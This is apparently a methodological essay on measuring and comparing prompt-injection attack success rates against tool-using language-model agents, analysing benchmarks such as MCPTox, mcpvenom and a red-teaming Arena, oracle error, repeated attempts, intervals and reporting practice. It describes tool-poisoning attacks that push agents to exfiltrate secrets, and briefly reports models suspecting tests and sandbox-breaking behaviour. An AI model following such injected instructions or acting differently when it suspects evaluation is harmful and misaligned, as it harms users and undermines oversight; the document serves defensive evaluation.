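A success rate describes past attacks, but readers usually want to know about future ones. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the rate as an *estimate* of an underlying probability, which statisticians call the *estimand*. In their analogy with medical trials, 65% of patients survive with a new treatment and 40% with the old one, but the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, and adding more patients wouldn't change that.

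In their account, two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

- *Conceptual coherence*: the two estimands are quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- *Measurement validity*: each rate accurately measures its own estimand.

They define a *probabilistic threat model* with three parts, *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*), to specify exactly what a rate estimates. The third column of this table adapts the threat model to tool servers.

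| Part | In a jailbreak test | In a tool-server test | What the tester has in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, the success criteria | Whether the response is really harmful | Whether the model really did what the attacker wanted | An oracle *J*, which can be wrong |
| *D*, the distribution of goals | The harmful requests of interest | The user tasks, tools, entry points and forbidden actions of interest | A finite list of scenarios |
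| *C*, the conditions | The attacker's access, information and resources | The same, plus the framework, filters and model settings | One particular setup |

For a single attempt per scenario, the estimand is the probability that an attack meets the true criteria in a scenario drawn from *D*. The measured rate is the average of the oracle's verdicts over *n* scenarios:

α = P(*s* = 1)

ASR = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) ÷ *n*

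A difference between two measured rates reflects a difference between the models only if *s*, *D* and *C* are the same in both measurements and the oracle and the list of scenarios represent them well.

Comparisons between types of attack often fail because of *D*. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories, so a benchmark's prompts may be much harder in one category than in another. The classes in mcpvenom have the same problem. Parameter binding succeeded more often than tool poisoning, but it was tested with only one attack text, which may simply have been a good one.

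Two attack success rates can be comparable even if they were measured with different procedures, and using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that they are. For example, someone who measures toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, but should use the same definition of toxic speech for both. Shaikh and Montaruli similarly had to write separate test code for each framework, because each has its own programming interface.

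### When the oracle makes different mistakes on different models

An oracle's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, both with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system but 90% and 30% on the second. Equal judge accuracy on both systems is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

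The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of models by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A tester who has estimated both error rates for each model, by checking a sample by hand, can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

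α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This works poorly for very resistant models. If a model's true attack success rate is 0.5%, an error of 0.5 percentage points in the false positive rate is as large as the success rate itself.

The forbidden outcome can also occur without an attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long inputs, models given no injected text still met the attacker's goal 3% of the time in a paper-review task and 2% in an email-summary task. An agent is unlikely to contact a monitored address by accident, but it might mark an important email as read by mistake during ordinary work.

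### Why DeepSeek-R1 has two such different rates

R1 is the only model that MCPTox and mcpvenom both list by the same name. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap between its two attack success rates.

| Candidate cause | Difference between the studies | Status as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | MCPTox counts calls that the model writes. mcpvenom counts them only if the framework sends them. | The difference is documented, but is unlikely to explain most of the gap |
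| Denominator | MCPTox leaves out invalid outputs. mcpvenom counts a run with no tool call as resistant. | The difference is documented. Its effect on R1 is conjecture |
| Attack set | The suites use different texts and scenarios. | The difference is documented. Its effect on R1 is conjecture |
| Presentation of tools | MCPTox writes the tools into the system prompt. mcpvenom passes them through a framework and a proxy. | The difference is documented. Its effect on R1 is conjecture |
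| Ability to call tools | mcpvenom has no runs without an attack. | Conjecture, with some indirect support |
| Model version | MCPTox gives no version of R1. | Conjecture |

mcpvenom's oracle is not stricter in every respect. It also counts calls to the hostile server's own tools, whereas Wang and colleagues class a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack.

If the oracle or the attack texts were the main cause of R1's drop, other DeepSeek models should show a similar one. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, with an attack success rate of 56.5% in MCPTox, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, with 44.0% in mcpvenom. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, compared with 67.3 for R1. This comparison is rough because the two V3 versions may differ in resistance, but it suggests that something specific to R1 contributed to its drop.

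The difference in denominators could explain the whole gap if R1 seldom produced a usable tool call in mcpvenom. Suppose it produced one in 5% of runs and followed the attacker's instructions in 70.9% of those. Its attack success rate would be 3.5% in mcpvenom, which counts the other 95% of runs as resistant, and 70.9% under MCPTox's rule, which excludes them.

mcpvenom's results by framework support this explanation. R1's rate was identical in all nine of the frameworks with similar overall rates. Three of the nine skipped one scenario for every model, so even a single success in each framework would have produced slightly different rates. R1 therefore almost certainly had no successful attacks against it in any of the nine, and all 19 came from AG2, Pydantic AI and smolagents. If most of the 19 occurred in smolagents, where models write code instead of structured requests, R1 was probably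 unable to make structured calls in this setup, and its low rate elsewhere is not evidence of resistance. The same reasoning applies to Gemma 3 27B, which also had identical rates in the nine frameworks.

Shaikh and Montaruli accessed all their models through a proxy to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Amazon's documentation lists text and reasoning as the content types in DeepSeek's replies, but not tool calls. This suggests that DeepSeek's R1 couldn't make tool calls in their tests, although the proxy could have extracted calls from its text. MCPTox put the tools in the system prompt, so R1 may have been able to write its calls as ordinary text there.

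Training on published attacks is a less likely cause, because DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before Invariant Labs described tool poisoning. However, the training data for a later version could have included such attacks.

Running the same scenarios without the poisoned text would be the best way to find out whether R1's attack success rate is low because the model can't use the tools. If R1 still made no calls to the honest tools, that would explain the low rate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) includes this kind of baseline. It reports the agent's success on user tasks without injections separately from its success on them under attack.

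Shaikh and Montaruli suggest comparing MCPTox's highest attack success rate, 72.8%, with their own highest, 49.7%. But the two studies tested different sets of models, used different attacks and defined success differently, so the gap doesn't show that requiring execution lowers the rate.

### Runs that end in errors

How errors are counted matters most for Claude Fable 5, which had 70 of them, nearly all requests blocked by the provider's content filter. Its attack success rate stays at 0.4% if the errors count as failed attacks but rises to 13.5% if they count as successes, which moves the model from first place to seventh.

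For a company that buys the filtered service, it makes more sense to count the blocked requests as both failed attacks and failed user tasks. The same requests are missing data for a company interested only in the model, and leaving them out could bias the attack success rate if the filter blocked the ones the model would have handled worst.

Of the 70 errors, 68 occurred in just two frameworks, CrewAI and Pydantic AI, although every framework used the same provider. The filter may also have blocked requests in the other frameworks, which may have recorded the blocked requests as ordinary replies with no tool calls. mcpvenom would then have counted those replies as resistant, and the filter would account for part of Fable 5's low rate. Shaikh and Montaruli don't report whether this happened.

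Errors make little difference at the other end of the ranking. Amazon Nova Pro had 42, mostly from service failures. It would still be the most vulnerable model if all of them counted as resistant, which would put its attack success rate at 45.8%. If all of them counted as vulnerable, the rate would be 53.6%.

### Repeated attempts

Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate in the Arena was 0.5% per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 39% for 100 attempts at that rate. One tester could report 0.5% and another 39% for the same model, and both could be right, because they would be estimating different quantities.

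Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The newer method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But the newer method generated 392 responses to each harmful prompt and kept the most promising, while the older one generated a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer method is better.

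They also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They sent 160 unmodified prompts to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, using settings that made its output highly random, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Similarly, an adaptive attack that gets 15 attempts against a tool-using agent has to beat 15 repetitions of a fixed text to show that adapting helped.

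The number of attempts can determine which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. The oracle that judges success also matters, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. When the testers repeated unmodified requests, they measured a 100% success rate by checking only for typical refusal phrases, but 50% by having a language model judge the answers.

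### Why the simple formula overestimates

Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. These invented cases all have the same average success rate per attempt:

| Success rate per attempt | Average | Scenarios broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in every scenario | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% in half the scenarios, zero in the rest | 0.5% | 32% |
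| 5% in a tenth of the scenarios, zero in the rest | 0.5% | 10% |

In the last case, further attempts barely help the attacker, because almost all the vulnerable scenarios have already broken and the others never will. For a given average, odds that differ between scenarios can only lower the expected share broken.

The Arena's results for Opus 4.5 show how large the error can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, they would be expected to break about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the shortfall may be because participants concentrated on certain scenarios.

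Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect when they varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They sent 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 configurations. The average success rate per attempt stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that worked at least once rose with temperature, because prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. A tester who reported only that share might wrongly conclude that a higher temperature makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

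Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can use a different text in each scenario. Suppose one poisoned description works in half of the scenarios and another works in the other half. An attacker who can choose a description for each scenario always succeeds, but one who must publish a single description succeeds half the time. Chouldechova and colleagues note that papers have used the name "Top-1" for both measures. They also distinguish rates on the prompts used to develop an attack from rates on new prompts. Picking the best text and scoring it on the same scenarios will usually exaggerate how well it works on new ones.

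### How precise a low rate is

A model that resists every attack in a test may still have a vulnerability rate above zero. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, reports *Wilson intervals*, which give a range of plausible true rates and work well when successes are rare. For an attack that failed in all 144 cases, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.6%. With no successes in *n* cases, the upper limit is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84).

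Applied to mcpvenom's counts, the same method gives these intervals for the three most resistant models:

| Model | Successes / verdicts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% | 0.8% to 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% | 1.0% to 3.5% |

The intervals for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 overlap almost completely, so mcpvenom can't establish which is more resistant. Both are clearly more resistant to this suite than Amazon Nova Pro.

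Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every cell as independent, and a model that resists a text in one framework is likely to resist it in the next. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge this, so they present their chi-squared statistics as descriptions rather than formal tests. At the extreme, if a model's result on each scenario were the same in all 12 frameworks, its 540 cells would contain no more information than 45. With no successful attacks, the upper limit of the interval would then be 7.9% rather than 0.7%.

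The Arena has a similar problem. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks in tool-use scenarios. An interval this narrow is justified only if the attempts are independent, but a few people made most of them, and participants reused templates. Analysts can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole scenarios or participants instead of single attempts.

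When two models are tested on the same scenarios, a paired test is more informative than comparing intervals. *McNemar's test* is a paired test that uses only the scenarios where the two outcomes differ. If the outcomes differ in six scenarios and the same model does better in all six, the exact *p*-value is 0.03, however many scenarios both models resisted. *Learning to Inject* uses this test to compare attacks on the same tasks. The scenarios still have to be independent, so the 12 framework results for one scenario should not count as 12 separate pairs.

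None of these methods corrects a poor measurement. If R1 couldn't call tools in mcpvenom, a narrower interval around 3.6% would only make the misleading result look more certain.

### Attacks that fail on a second run

The 93.5% agreement between mcpvenom's two full runs is well above the roughly 65% expected if each verdict were random with the same overall success rate. But the agreement is high partly because most cells were resistant both times.

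The overall rate barely changed between the runs, so about as many cells must have become vulnerable as stopped being vulnerable. If all 635 changes were between these two verdicts, around 15% of the attacks that succeeded in one run failed in the other, while only 4% to 5% of those that failed in one run succeeded in the other. A list of individual successful attacks is therefore less reliable than the 93.5% suggests. This matters most for the best models, whose order can change with a few verdicts.

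The Arena's replays show more variation. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the sampled attacks worked again on the model they had first broken, about the same share as for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that the original successes weren't mostly luck, because if every attack had the same 0.5% chance against Opus 4.5, almost none would have worked a second time.

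An attack that fails on replay may still be dangerous, because a text that works half the time will fail about half its replays, and an attacker can send it again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that a single refusal doesn't rule out a harmful response to the same request later. One replay can't distinguish a text that works half the time from one that worked once by chance.

### Exposure to published attacks

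A comparison between two models can be unfair even when they take exactly the same test. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer who runs a fixed benchmark on one version of a system and again on the next, unaware that the new version's training data included the benchmark's text. The second result no longer measures the same thing as the first.

Published attack suites create this risk for tool servers, and models differ in their exposure to them. Wang and colleagues released the MCPTox dataset, so developers of later models could have trained on it, deliberately or not. The Arena's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. They gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Developers that took part had more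 material to train on than those that didn't.

Training on known attacks is also a legitimate defence. If it teaches a model to ignore instructions in tool results generally, the model's lower attack success rate reflects a real improvement. The comparison is misleading if the model has learned only to recognise the wording of published attacks.

A tester can distinguish these cases by writing new attacks of the same types and keeping them private. The tester can then compare the difficulty of the two sets by running both on a model that predates them. Suppose this older model fails 40% of the time on both the published and the private attacks, while a newer model fails 2% of the time on the published ones and 20% on the private ones. The newer model is more resistant, but its published rate makes the improvement look much larger than it is. Without the older model's results, the tester couldn't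 rule out that the private attacks were harder to resist.

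## What a report of results should contain

Readers can judge whether two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers publish enough detail about both. Developers' reports matter most, because their tests produce most of the public data on model safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### What developers publish

Developers usually describe their tests in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. According to the technology site VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, breaks down the attack success rate by the agent's setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. The table combines figures from that card with later ones for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Opus 4.8 figures come from the personal website cozypet, and the Opus 5 figures come from Schneier and from The Decoder's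 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
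| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark from the 2025 challenge, 100 attempts | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 appears immune to attacks in the first row, but in the fourth row attackers usually succeeded, even with safeguards on. A single figure for this model would be useless to a company that didn't know which setting it came from.

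OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, 2.87% succeeded. That is 1.4 times Opus 5's rate for 15 attempts, but 14 times its rate for one attempt. The comparison means little unless we know how many attempts OpenAI allowed, and even then the two companies may have used very different attacks.

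Anthropic's tests also change from one card to the next, and it assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. The 9.6% for Opus 4.8 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how much the newer model improved. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the newer benchmark, which allows a direct comparison.

According to the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. But Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5, working as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated, and warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. A low rate of successful injections therefore doesn't mean that a model is cautious in general.

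Gray Swan launched a public tracker in late 2026 to collect independent results. On prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, iAfrica reports. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last, at 94.3%.

Anthropic's own figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 would have put that model ahead of Argon. The tracker may have used other attacks or other Claude models, or the difference may be due to chance, so merging the two lists would be a mistake. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also developed safety benchmarks with Nvidia, but this doesn't appear to have improved Nvidia's ranking.

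### Official guidance

CAISI stresses that security evaluations have to keep changing, because real attackers look for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. A report that follows this advice should state when the testers wrote their attacks and whether they adapted them to the model. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI described what the hijacked agents did, such as sending phishing emails, running malware and leaking login credentials. These descriptions help readers judge how serious a failure is, which they can't do from a rate alone.

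According to Dziemian and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute helped design the Arena's scenarios and commented on its scoring. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute was also one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November 2026 release.

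OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, labels tool poisoning MCP03:2025 in its list for MCP. Shared labels help readers match attack types across studies, but only if they are narrow enough. Shaikh and Montaruli assign each of their 25 attack classes a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Eleven share CWE-74, a general entry for injection. These include both poisoned descriptions and instructions in tool results, so a report should name the entry point as well as the catalogue number.

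### Twelve items to report

The errors that testers and readers have made with published rates suggest a list of twelve items.

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot and date | The dated version and the days of the test | Applying an old result to an updated model |
| Surrounding software | Framework and server versions, and the full system prompt | Crediting the model with protection that came from elsewhere |
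| Reasoning setting | Whether reasoning was on, and how much the model could do | Treating two modes of a model as one, when their rates can differ by over 30 points |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and which model replied | Crediting the model with what a filter or another model did |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | What the attacker saw, where the texts came from, and the attempts per scenario | Comparing one attempt with a hundred |
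| Oracle | The exact rule, and its error rates on a hand-checked sample | Counting refusals that quote the attack as successes |
| Counts | Successes, attempts and scenarios behind every rate | Taking a difference of two cases for a real one |
| Errors and refusals | The number of each, and whether the denominator includes them | Ranking a model first when another rule would put it seventh |
| Task success without attack | The share of user tasks completed when there is no attacker's text | Mistaking a model that can't use the tools for a safe one |
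| Results by attack type | Counts for each model and each entry point | Choosing a model that is weak against the likeliest attack |
| Repeat runs | The number of runs, and how many verdicts changed | Relying on a result that was luck |
| Component at fault | Model, framework or host, server, or protocol | Replacing the model when the server needs a patch |

Several of these items are easy to get wrong even when a tester tries to report them.

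Outside evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one customers get. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. That test didn't concern prompt injection, but a model's resistance to prompt injection could also change between testing and release.

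The model named in a test isn't always the one that replied. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards passed queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, on average in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A test full of instructions to steal passwords might trigger the cybersecurity filter far more often than ordinary use does, so a rate published for Fable 5.2 could partly reflect the behavior of Opus 4.8.

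The safeguards also change between versions. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. A difference between the injection rates of these two versions could therefore come from the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so testers with access to Mythos could run the same attacks on both to measure how much Fable's additional safeguards contribute.

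A report should include the system prompt, the temperature and the maximum output length, since Chouldechova and colleagues count all three as part of the configuration under test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. This result concerns requests from users, but a system prompt could also affect how a model treats instructions in a tool result.

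A report's description of the attacker's budget should include where the attack texts came from as well as the number of attempts. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded nine times as often on the benchmark of strong attacks that The Decoder describes as they did in the Arena.

Reports may soon also need to state how often the model said it suspected a test, and the attack success rate with and without those runs. A model that resists an attack because it suspects a test might not resist the same attack in real use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

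### The list applied to mcpvenom

Shaikh and Montaruli's study is a good one to check against the list because it is recent, covers many models and has unusually thorough documentation.

| Item | In the study? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot and date | Partly | The tests ran on 22–24 July 2026, but 8 of the 18 model identifiers have no date |
| Surrounding software | Yes | Versions of all eleven frameworks, public server code and one system prompt for all models |
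| Reasoning setting | No | – |
| Safeguards | Partly | The provider's filter blocked some Fable 5 requests; the filter settings for each model are missing |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Yes | One fixed text per scenario, a single turn and no feedback |
| Oracle | Yes | The matching rules, and a hand review of 1,259 transcripts |
| Counts | Yes | By model, framework and attack class |
| Errors and refusals | Partly | Errors by cause, but numbers of explicit refusals for only two models |
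| Task success without attack | No | The study names this as a limitation |
| Results by attack type | Partly | Rates for each class, but with all the models combined |
| Repeat runs | Yes | Two complete runs, in which no framework's rate changed by more than 1.6 points |
| Component at fault | Partly | Explanations for the unusual frameworks, but no log of where each attack stopped |

The study meets five of the twelve items fully and five partly. The two it omits, a baseline and the reasoning setting, both affect the ranking of the models. The low rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model can run with or without reasoning, readers need to know which mode was tested, and they still can't tell whether the model would do better or worse in the other mode.

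Reporting the reasoning setting would have taken one line per model. A full baseline, repeating every combination of model, framework and scenario without the poisoned text, would have required another 9,720 runs. But running five ordinary tasks for each of the 216 combinations of model and framework would take 1,080 runs and be enough to reveal a model that never calls a tool.

Breaking down the attack classes by model would also be useful. A company worried about poisoned parameters can see from the study how often this attack succeeded across all models, but not how often it succeeded against the model the company wants to use.

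Shaikh and Montaruli published their test program, so other researchers could add the missing runs. They would also have to repeat some of the original tests, because the eight undated identifiers may by then refer to updated models.

The Arena's report has different strengths. It covers the reasoning setting and the safeguards, but the contest had no repeat runs.

### Whether to publish the attacks

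Other researchers can check a result most easily if they have the attack texts, but criminals can use the texts too. The two studies handled this differently.

Shaikh and Montaruli released all 45 scenarios. The attack texts tell the model to send a made-up secret to a server the researchers control, and they use techniques that were mostly public already. One of the most effective forms is a direct instruction to read a file and send its contents to an address. Publishing such texts probably gives attackers little they couldn't write themselves. The main drawback is that developers can now train models on the scenarios.

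The Arena's organisers shared most of their attacks only with the developers concerned, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. They published the 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, the test environment without the remaining attack texts, and general descriptions of the templates that worked on many models. Researchers can ask the organisers to evaluate a model on the full benchmark.

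The case for keeping the attacks secret is much stronger here than for mcpvenom, because the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on every other model too. Anyone who obtained them could have used them immediately against products built on those models, and developers can't remove a weakness from a model quickly. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers may never update it.

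But the 95 public attacks are of little use for checking the Arena's main findings. They make up only 3.5% of the 2,679 replayed attacks, and the organisers chose texts that had failed on closed models, so those models should score close to zero on them. Readers therefore can't use the public set to confirm that Claude is more resistant than Gemini, or that attacks on strong models transfer better. The choice also shifts the risk from users of the closed models to users of Qwen, because the texts work on Qwen.

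Outsiders have to trust the organisers and two government institutes for the rest. Several of the paper's authors work for developers whose models were tested, which makes an independent check more valuable.

The organisers could allow more checking without releasing the texts. They could publish a table with one row per replayed attack, listing the scenario, the source model, the result on each target and an anonymous number for the attack's author. Researchers could then compare only attacks from the scenarios where Opus failed, or check how much the results depend on a few prolific participants. Checking the judges' rulings would require the transcripts, but a trusted outside group could review a random sample of them under a confidentiality agreement.

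The organisers could also publish the attack texts later, once most users have moved to models that resist them. Researchers could then correct errors in the published results, though people who still use old open-weight models would remain exposed. On balance, it seems right to keep widely applicable attacks private for a time, provided that the results for each attack are public from the start.

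### Identifiers and fixes for model weaknesses

A server flaw, such as the missing path check in Anthropic's Git server, can get a CVE number and be fixed with a patch. Users can look up which versions have the flaw, and a tester can confirm the fix by sending the forbidden path again. A correct check rejects that path every time, whichever model wrote the call.

Prompt injection can have a CVE number too, at least when it affects a specific product. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could steal data without any action by the user, has the number CVE-2025-32711, as Cross notes. This makes sense because the vendor can change parts of the product other than the model. In the calendar example, the host could ask the user before inviting anyone from outside the company. The attack on the guest list would then fail unless the user agreed, even if the model followed the hidden instruction.

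A flaw in the model alone is harder to define. One failed replay of an attack doesn't prove that the developer has fixed anything, and slightly different text may exploit the same weakness. If every wording had its own number, the catalogue would grow endlessly, but a single entry for "follows instructions in tool results" would apply to every model the Arena tested and would never be closed.

A newer version of a model can be more vulnerable than the previous one. On the benchmark from the 2025 challenge, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to cozypet. Anthropic acknowledged the decline in robustness in the card's executive summary. Server updates can also bring back old flaws, but developers can test for each known flaw before every release. The equivalent test for a model gives a rate of successful attacks,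 so somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable.

Even a model that resists every attack in a test may be vulnerable. Opus 5 did so in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested from this that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browser agents. But with no successes in 129 independent cases, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.9%, and an attacker who knows the defence may succeed more often than the attacks in the test.

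An identifier could still be useful for a well-defined attack template, such as the Arena's simulation with a control panel, which worked on nine models. The entry would list the affected snapshots and the success rate for each, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. For example, it might show 60 successes in 200 attempts on one snapshot and 2 in 200 on the next, rather than marking the attack as "fixed". Companies could then see whether an update had helped against an attack they cared about.

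Someone would have to maintain these entries, test new snapshots, and keep the attack texts private. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already hold the Arena's attacks, so they could do this without relying on the developers. A developer could contest a rate, but it couldn't close an entry just by releasing a new model.
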